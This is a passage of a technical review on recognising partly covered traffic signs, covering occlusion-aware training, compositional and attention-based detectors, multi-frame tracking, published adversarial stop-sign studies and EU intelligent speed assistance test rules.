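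Researchers trained two versions of each of four classifiers, one on 845 unaltered images and one on 5,786 covered ones. They tested both versions on covered images, grouped into seven bands by how much of the bounding box was covered. Training on covered images raised GoogLeNet's accuracy by 17% when 61% to 70% of the box was covered, but lowered it by 2% when 1% to 10% was covered.

The other networks also gained under heavy covering, but some lost more under light covering. AlexNet and VGG19 lost about 15% in the least-covered band. ResNet50 lost less than 2% there, but did better than its original version only when more than 40% of the box was covered. The test had no band of uncovered signs, so these losses are only an estimate of what the networks would lose on clear signs.

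The covers may not account for all of the gains. The covered training set was almost seven times as large as the original and had a different balance of signs. The 40 km/h sign went from 15 images to 910, while the 130 km/h sign went from 30 to only 100. A fairer comparison would have used 5,786 uncovered images with the same balance as the covered set, made by shifting and rescaling the originals.

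The test also favoured the networks trained on covers, because the same program made the covers in the training and test sets from the same ten pictures. The networks may have learned to ignore those ten pictures, which would help little with other covers. Dineley and colleagues warn that a network might instead learn to identify the sign from its cover, but that seems less likely, since the program's randomly chosen covers should reveal little about the sign.

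The test set has 2,260 images per band, but these probably came from only 226 photographs. The number of images for every type of sign is a multiple of ten, which suggests that each photograph was used ten times in every band.

### Do pasted covers help with real ones?

Dineley and colleagues trained detectors with artificial covers and tested them on artificial covers. Gimaletdinova and colleagues tested this kind of training on real covers, but without a proper comparison. Kortylewski, He and colleagues made that comparison for vehicles, though it is still missing for signs. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, they trained a VGG-16 classifier on clear photographs from COCO, with and without pasted covers, and tested every version on the same photographs of vehicles behind real objects.

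On vehicles that were 40% to 60% hidden, VGG-16 scored 79% after training only on photographs of fully visible vehicles. Masking random square patches during training raised the score to 88%, and using a more varied mixture of white, noisy and textured patches and cut-out objects raised it to 90%. On vehicles that were 60% to 80% hidden, the three versions scored 63%, 75% and 81%, though that group had only 73 photographs. All three still scored about 99% on fully visible vehicles.

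Training with artificial covers can evidently prepare a network for real ones, even if the covers are plain squares. The low end of the range that Gimaletdinova and colleagues report could be due to small test sets, a custom network that was already weak, or training images that all had something pasted on them. Covered signs may also be harder to recognise than covered vehicles. Some of a car's wheels, windows or lights may stay visible, but if a branch hides the arrow on a turn-left sign, training cannot recover its direction. The layouts that Bayzidi and colleagues found by search could be useful for training on such signs, because random covers seldom hide a whole symbol.

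The loss that Dineley and colleagues found at low levels of covering also appears avoidable. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* reports that hiding parts of training images had previously shown no benefit for ordinary accuracy on large datasets. Combining this method with batch augmentation, which puts several altered copies of each image into the same training step, raised the accuracy of high-capacity networks on ImageNet.

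Detectors also benefit from training on artificially covered images. In *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, researchers trained Faster R-CNN on uncovered vehicles and tested it on COCO photographs sorted into five levels of real covering. At the heaviest level, the detector's AP was 25 (out of 100). Masking out squares in the training images raised this to 33, and pasting people, animals and plants over the vehicles raised it to 46. At the lightest level, AP rose from 82 to 84 with masking and 85 with pasting.

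For this test, the researchers set Faster R-CNN's confidence threshold to zero and counted only its highest-scoring box. The gains therefore show that this box had the right position and label more often, but not that it would pass an ordinary threshold.

### Detecting a sign from its most distinctive patches

Before neural networks became standard, many detectors slid a template of the whole sign across the image and scored the match at each position. If something covered part of the sign, that part no longer matched the template and the score fell. In *D-patches*, Rehman, Riaz and colleagues (2017) replaced the whole template with discriminative patches, the regions of a sign that differ most from their surroundings. The program finds these patches during training and then classifies signs using only them.

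Rehman and colleagues also noticed that duplicate detections are distributed differently around real signs than around false alarms. D-patches uses these duplicates as votes for or against a candidate instead of just deleting them. This could help with a covered sign whose individual detections all have mediocre scores.

On partly covered signs in a new Korean dataset, the method was 4.0% more accurate than other well-known methods. It also found every sign in the German detection benchmark, so it showed no measurable loss in detecting ordinary signs. *New Dark Area Sensitive Tone Mapping*, a later paper on night-time images, reports that the method was 72.37% accurate on the Korean set and that it failed on poorly lit signs.

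The 4.0% figure comes from comparing D-patches with different detectors, so it doesn't show how much the patches contributed. The most distinctive patches of a sign are likely to be its critical regions, and a detector that uses only those patches might do worse than one that uses a whole template if a sticker covers them.

The successor, *Efficient coarser-to-fine holistic traffic sign detection for occlusion handling* (2018), partly addresses this with a second classifier that looks at all the patches together and identifies where the sign is covered. It raises the scores of regions that contain the sign and lowers those of regions that contain the occluder. On partly covered Korean signs, this method did 2.2% better than the previous best methods, and accuracy on the German benchmark stayed at 100%. Another version, which uses colour to choose where to search, is five times as fast and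 slightly less accurate.

Mannan, Javed and colleagues (2022), in *Cognition based Recognition of Partially Occluded Traffic Signs*, also recognise signs from the visible parts only, using features from a method modelled on convolutional networks. They report an average precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.79 on a mixture of signs with real covers and signs with artificial ones. These averages combine different amounts of covering and don't separate the two kinds of cover.

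### Giving the occluder a model of its own

A network can also model the occluder separately. Kortylewski and colleagues built a compositional network that uses the layers of an ordinary convolutional network but replaces the final classifier. For each class, it learns which local features to expect at each position, such as a tyre at the bottom of a car. It then calculates how well the features in a new image match those expected.

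The ten-cell stop sign, with six visible cells and four behind leaves, shows why this needs an occluder model. Suppose each visible cell has a fit of 0.5 with "stop" and 0.2 with "no entry". The leafy cells fit neither class well, but by chance their fits are 0.001 with "stop" and 0.005 with "no entry". The network multiplies the fits of all the cells for each class. The visible cells favour "stop" by 2.5⁶, or about 244 to 1, but the leafy cells favour "no entry" by 5⁴, or 625 to 1, so the network would classify the sign as "no entry".

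Now add an occluder model that has a fit of 0.1 with any leafy or visible cell. In each cell, the network uses either the class or the occluder, whichever fits better. The leafy cells then count 0.1 for both classes and cancel out, so the visible cells decide, and "stop" wins by 244 to 1. The cells where the occluder fits better also form a map of what is hidden. (The full version also includes a fixed weight for how likely covering is.)

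The network learns its occluder models from random photographs that contain none of the objects it has to recognise, so unlike OASIC's classifiers, it doesn't need examples of covered objects.

After training only on clear photographs, the compositional network recognised 86% of vehicles that were 60% to 80% hidden by real objects. VGG-16 recognised 81% even after training with varied covers, but the difference is only four vehicles in 73 photographs. Training the compositional network with those covers as well raised its result to 90%. It recognised 99.4% of clear vehicles with either kind of training.

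The network located white boxes more accurately than natural objects, which have irregular outlines, so leaves would probably be among the harder cases. According to a longer version of the paper, networks of this kind can become robust by locating the occluder or by learning features that an occluder hardly disturbs, and those that did both were the most robust.

The main difficulty in detection is drawing a box around the whole object when only part of it is visible. The compositional detector therefore learns which features to expect around the centre of an object and around two opposite corners of its box. A piece of a stop sign's right-hand rim can then help locate the left edge, even if a branch hides it.

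The detector also separates an object from its surroundings. It calculates the fit at each position as

*fit* = *ω* × *fit with the usual surroundings* + (1 − *ω*) × *fit with the object*.

If *ω* is high, a detector may mistake a patch of empty blue sky for a heavily covered aeroplane. The table shows AP on vehicles covered by real objects after training on photographs without real covers.

| Detector | Lightest covering | Middle level | Heaviest covering |
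|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, clear training images | 82 | 59 | 25 |
| Faster R-CNN, objects pasted in training | 85 | 66 | 46 |
| Compositional detector, *ω* = 0.2 | 89 | 78 | 60 |
| Compositional detector, *ω* = 0 | 92 | 76 | 54 |

An object's surroundings help detectors recognise it when little of it is visible, but slightly hurt recognition when most of it is visible. A pole or a junction might have the same effect for road signs.

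In a separate test on uncovered vehicles, the compositional detector scored lower than Faster R-CNN, at 93 or 94, depending on *ω*, against 98. Its score depended heavily on voting for the corners. When the researchers kept the compositional classifier but took its boxes from the region-proposal stage of Faster R-CNN, the score on uncovered vehicles fell to between 73 and 74. The detection step takes 0.3 seconds per image, which is slow for use in a car, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time.

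The compositional classifier did poorly in the study by Kassaw and colleagues, so the same gains may not appear everywhere. But the animals in that study bend and turn, while signs are flat and rigid and usually face the road, so signs should better suit a network that expects each part in a fixed position. *Indian TSR for partial occlusion using GDNN* (Sanyal, Mohapatra and Dash, 2024) applied the idea to Indian road signs. According to Gimaletdinova and colleagues, this network did better than ordinary ones on partly covered signs.

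### Attention modules and wider filters

Recent sign detectors often include an attention module, a small component that multiplies a network's features by weights it calculates from the image. It is simpler than the attention in a transformer because it makes features stronger or weaker without combining information from distant patches.

*Lane and Traffic Sign Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a YOLOv8 detector for Indian roads that includes a widely used module called CBAM. CBAM first gives a weight to each channel, meaning each kind of feature, such as red edges or leafy texture, and then to each position in the image. In the ten-cell example, the plain mean was 0.4 because the six visible cells each scored 1 and the four leafy cells each scored −0.5. If the module gives the visible cells a weight of 0.9 and the leafy ones 0.2, the mean rises to (6 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.2 × 0.5) /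 10 = 0.5. This improvement depends on the module having learned to give leaves a low weight, which its design does not guarantee.

Wang and colleagues combine two such ideas in a detector for covered signs. DualConv processes the features along two parallel paths, so that some information gets through when part of a sign is blocked. SEAM, a spatial attention module, strengthens the visible regions. They also built the Jinzhou Traffic Sign dataset of covered signs for training and testing. In their abstract, they report better performance on this set and on Tsinghua-Tencent 100K, the street scenes that Zhu and colleagues collected, but they don't give the size of the gain or mention any effect on clear signs.

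In tests on vehicles, better training images gave an ordinary network, VGG-16, nearly all the benefit of an attention mechanism. Kortylewski and colleagues also tested TDAPNet, which uses attention to mask out covered features in its early layers. When both networks had trained only on clear photographs, TDAPNet recognised 88% of vehicles that were 40% to 60% hidden by real objects, compared with 79% for VGG-16. When both had also trained with varied pasted covers, the figures were 91% and 90%. TDAPNet was then slightly worse on clear vehicles, at 98.1% against 99.3%.

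Few studies of new sign detectors include a comparison like this, but some test the same change on covered and ordinary signs. *Blocked-traffic-sign detection algorithm based on improved RT-DETR* modifies a fast detection transformer to use dilated filters, which leave gaps between the pixels they read. A filter with nine values normally spans 3 by 3 pixels, but with gaps of one pixel it spans 5 by 5, so it can connect parts of a sign on either side of a twig. The researchers also changed the training objective to reward more accurate boxes.

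The changes raised the detector's mAP from 89.5 to 94.2, a gain of 4.7 points, on a new set of 1,126 images of signs behind vehicles, under attached objects, in shadow or in bad weather. The same changes brought gains of 3.1 and 2.4 points on two public datasets that don't specialise in covered signs, so at least half of the improvement probably has little to do with covering. The modified detector also has 26% fewer parameters than the original and runs 18.5% faster.

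## What does a missed sign in one image mean for a moving car?

A car films each sign many times, so a detector that misses half of all covered signs in single photographs would not necessarily make the car miss half of them on the road. At 50 km/h, a car takes just over three seconds to get from 50 metres to 5 metres away from a sign. A camera running at 20 frames per second records about 65 images in that time.

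If the detector has a 50% chance of missing the sign in each frame, and its misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the sign in all ten of ten frames is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

But frames of the same sign are rarely independent. Suppose half of all snowy signs have snow over a critical region, and the detector misses these in every frame but finds the rest in every frame. The single-image miss rate is still 50%, but the chance of detecting a sign at least once is also 50%, whether the car films ten frames or a thousand. The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the detector never finds 40% of the signs and misses the others in one frame out of six, the single-image miss rate is again 50%. Ten frames would then be enough to find 60% of the signs, and more frames wouldn't help.

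One detection may not be enough either. Many systems use a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object across frames. To avoid reacting to brief false alarms, the tracker may ignore a sign until the detector has found it in several frames in a row. If the tracker needs four detections in a row and each frame has an independent 50% chance of a miss, the chance of getting four in a row is 25% in ten frames and 75% in 40.

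### Snow stays in place, but branches shift

Driving closer to a sign makes it larger in the image, which helps if the visible part was too small to recognise. A sign 25 pixels wide at 60 metres is 50 pixels wide at 30 metres and 100 at 15 metres. But snow, dirt and stickers hide the same part of a sign from any distance, so driving closer doesn't reveal a hidden digit. In the field test by Bayzidi and colleagues, classifiers correctly recognised a 30 km/h sign with stickers in fewer than 1% of the frames from a whole approach.

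Unlike a sticker, a branch in front of the sign can hide less of it as the car approaches. Suppose a stop sign 76 cm wide stands 4 metres to the side of the camera's path, and a branch 60 cm wide hangs 5 metres in front of it. The branch can hide most of the sign's width from 50 metres away and none of it from 20 metres, because the line of sight shifts sideways by 60 cm where it passes the branch. If the branch hangs only half a metre in front of the sign, the line of sight shifts by just 6 cm, so the leaves hide almost the same part of the sign from both distances.

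The sign can also become hidden as the car approaches. Another branch might not block the view until the car is 20 metres away. A car soon gets past a parked van, but a lorry driving alongside at the same speed could hide a sign for the whole approach.

### The dispute over altered stop signs

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether altered stop signs that fool a classifier on cropped images would also fool a detector on video. In July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such alterations lose their effect as the distance changes. They photographed small printed stop signs from two distances. From half a metre, the YOLO detector found 65% of the ordinary signs and 29% of those with the most effective alteration. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the ordinary signs and 27% of the altered ones. The alteration made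 almost no difference at that distance, but YOLO also missed most of the ordinary signs, so this is weak evidence that altered signs are harmless.

In October, the same group ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on other researchers' videos of altered signs that had fooled classifiers. Both detectors found these signs about as well as ordinary ones, according to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. The group suggested that close cropping of the signs had removed most of the changes in size and angle that a detector has to handle. A detector's boxes also shift around a sign, and the detector can use the sign's surroundings.

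By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had made altered signs that did fool both detectors in edited video (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Printed versions worked less well. Two of the three fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third had a much more extreme pattern and was more effective, though the tree behind it may have contributed.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues replied in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They filmed new altered signs, starting about 9 metres away and continuing until the signs left the picture. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

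| Alteration | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

A detector can therefore miss an altered sign in most frames of a video. The alterations worked less well against Faster R-CNN, probably because the researchers had designed them for YOLOv2. They don't report how often the detectors missed an ordinary sign filmed in the same way, so the alterations may not have caused all the misses.

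YOLOv2 still detected the sign with stickers in 84 of the 230 outdoor frames, and those detections might be enough for a car to stop. But they were especially frequent once the stickers had started to move out of the picture, when the car would be almost level with the sign. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether their signs would defeat a complete driving system.

### Finding the sign in time to brake

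Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this in a simulator. They filmed printed stop signs on a real road, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and fed detections to a simulated car at those rates. The most effective of the existing alterations to the signs made a detector miss the sign 71% of the time on average. Yet none of the alterations made the car run a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph, because the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car needed to brake.

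The average was misleading because many of the misses happened far from the sign. The table shows YOLOv5's detection rates for an ordinary sign and an altered one.

| Distance | Ordinary sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% |

The stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its deceleration. At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), hard braking at 6 m/s² takes about 20 metres, and YOLOv5 usually finds the altered sign before the car is that close. Gentler braking at 3.4 m/s² takes 36 metres, and at that distance YOLOv5 never finds it. When the researchers simulated gentler braking, the car ran the altered stop sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

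Snow could have a similar effect if it delays detection until the car is close. A test of covered signs should therefore record whether the detector finds the sign and how far away the car is when it first does.

The simulation may also make tracking look more reliable than it is. It randomly set whether the detector found the sign in each frame, using only the average detection rate for that distance. If a covering causes many misses in a row, the tracker could lose the sign even if the average rate is the same. Tracking also gave little protection against signs that Wang and colleagues redesigned to defeat the whole driving system, and the car failed to stop at those in about 70% of runs.

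### Cars that remember a sign

Some cars keep a sign in memory long after it has gone out of view. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been.

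Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every trial, and cleared it only after passing its position. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, did not have the sign in memory after 20 seconds.

This kind of memory would help if a lorry hid a sign after the car had recognised it, but not if snow prevented recognition for the whole approach. All the signs in the memory test were uncovered when they first came into view, so the test doesn't show how much of a sign has to be visible for a car to store it.

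The researchers also tested stop signs and 25 mph signs with patterns designed to hide them from detectors. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, 28 had no effect. The other two hid stop signs from the same car in all three attempts. The tests took place in sunny weather on the roof of a car park at 5 mph, so the cars had much longer to recognise each sign than they would on a road.

To estimate the effect of memory, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into stretches, each long enough for a car to store a sign. A pattern has to hide the sign in every stretch, so they multiply the miss rates. If the miss rate is 80% in each of five stretches, the chance of missing the sign in all of them is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For one older sticker design, an average miss rate of 57% gave a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. Multiplying assumes that misses in different stretches are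 independent, so this method would underestimate the risk from snow that covers the same critical part of the sign throughout.

A car that stores the signs it detects can also store mistakes. If it has a 20% chance of detecting a nonexistent sign on each of five stretches of road, it has a 67% chance of storing at least one false sign. A misread speed limit could also persist, depending on whether a later reading replaces it. The study didn't test this.

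### Tracking and repeated signs

A tracker has to predict where a sign will appear in the next frame, but a sign's size and position change faster as the car gets closer. A sign that grows from 37 to 50 pixels wide as the car moves from 40 to 30 metres away grows from 75 to 150 pixels between 20 and 10 metres. Lazar and colleagues therefore built a tracker that allows for this acceleration. Their complete system missed 0.49% of signs in a test of 221,068 sequences from their company's recordings. This is an overall figure, so the rate for heavily covered signs could be much higher.

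Tracking can also save computing power, but using it this way makes partly covered signs easier to miss. The system in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) runs its detector only on some frames and uses a tracker to estimate where each sign is in the frames between. If it ran the detector on every fifth frame, it could miss a sign that was visible through a gap in the leaves for only three frames.

Roads often repeat a speed limit, so a car that misses a partly covered sign may be able to read the next one. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that recognised only 54% of 39 speed limit signs at roadworks, with many of the misses in fog or rain at night. It still read at least one sign in nine of the ten video clips. A later sign can't make up for a missed stop sign, because the driver has to stop at that junction.

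### Rebuilding a hidden sign from several frames

If a branch hides the left half of a sign in one frame and the right half in another, a program can combine the two visible halves. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* describes a method of this kind that Luo, Wu and Li developed in 2023. The method finds the sign by its colour and shape, and uses the car's speed to help merge the frames into one complete image. They report that it restored obscured signs while the car was moving and kept the signs' geometry intact.

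A simple way to merge aligned frames is to take the median value of each pixel. With five frames, a point on a red sign stays red if leaves cover it in two of them, but takes the colour of the leaves if they cover it in three. Snow that stays in place covers the same points in all five frames, so merging can't remove it. The program also has to find the sign before it can rebuild it, which may be impossible if too much of the sign is covered.

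The roadworks study ran into another difficulty when merging frames of electronic message boards in which parts of the lettering were missing. Neighbouring frames were often missing the same strokes, and frames taken farther apart showed the board from too different an angle. The program could correct only for sideways and vertical shifts, so the merged text came out in fragments. Covered signs could pose the same problem, because a branch may take many frames to move out of the way, and by then the sign's size and angle in the image have changed.

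### Looking up the speed limit on a map

A map can supply a speed limit even when snow hides the whole sign, but it may be out of date or lack temporary limits at roadworks. The system also needs a rule for choosing between the map's limit and the camera's reading when they differ. Always using the map would mean ignoring correct readings of temporary signs, but the system can't always use the camera either, because it would then accept misreadings of half-covered signs.

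It is unclear how many cars combine the two. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition and found no evidence of this combination for 12 of them, though a manual might not mention it.

### What European tests require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets rules for intelligent speed assistance, which shows drivers the speed limit and either warns them or slows the car if they exceed it. A system can use cameras, electronic maps or signals from roadside equipment. If it relies on maps, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. The system must stay reliable for 14 years, so owners may have to pay for updates in the last seven.

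The system has to determine the limit within two seconds of passing a numerical speed limit sign, but the September 2023 version of the regulation applies this only to signs that are "not partially or fully covered", for example by foliage, snow or dirt. The requirement also applies only if the system has an unobstructed view of the sign for at least one second, without fog, heavy rain or snow affecting visibility.

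The test signs must meet the same condition, so the required tests don't include covered signs. Testers use at least three different numerical signs. When they test recognition by observation, the signs' positions must not be on the car's map at the start, so the system can't pass by looking up the limits.

A separate test drive covers 400 km of public roads, at least 15% of it in darkness. The system must have the correct speed limit for 90% of the total distance and at least 80% on each of three types of road. The route may include covered signs, but the European Commission applies the same sign conditions to this drive, so stretches governed by covered signs apparently don't have to count. A car could therefore pass all these tests without recognising any covered signs.
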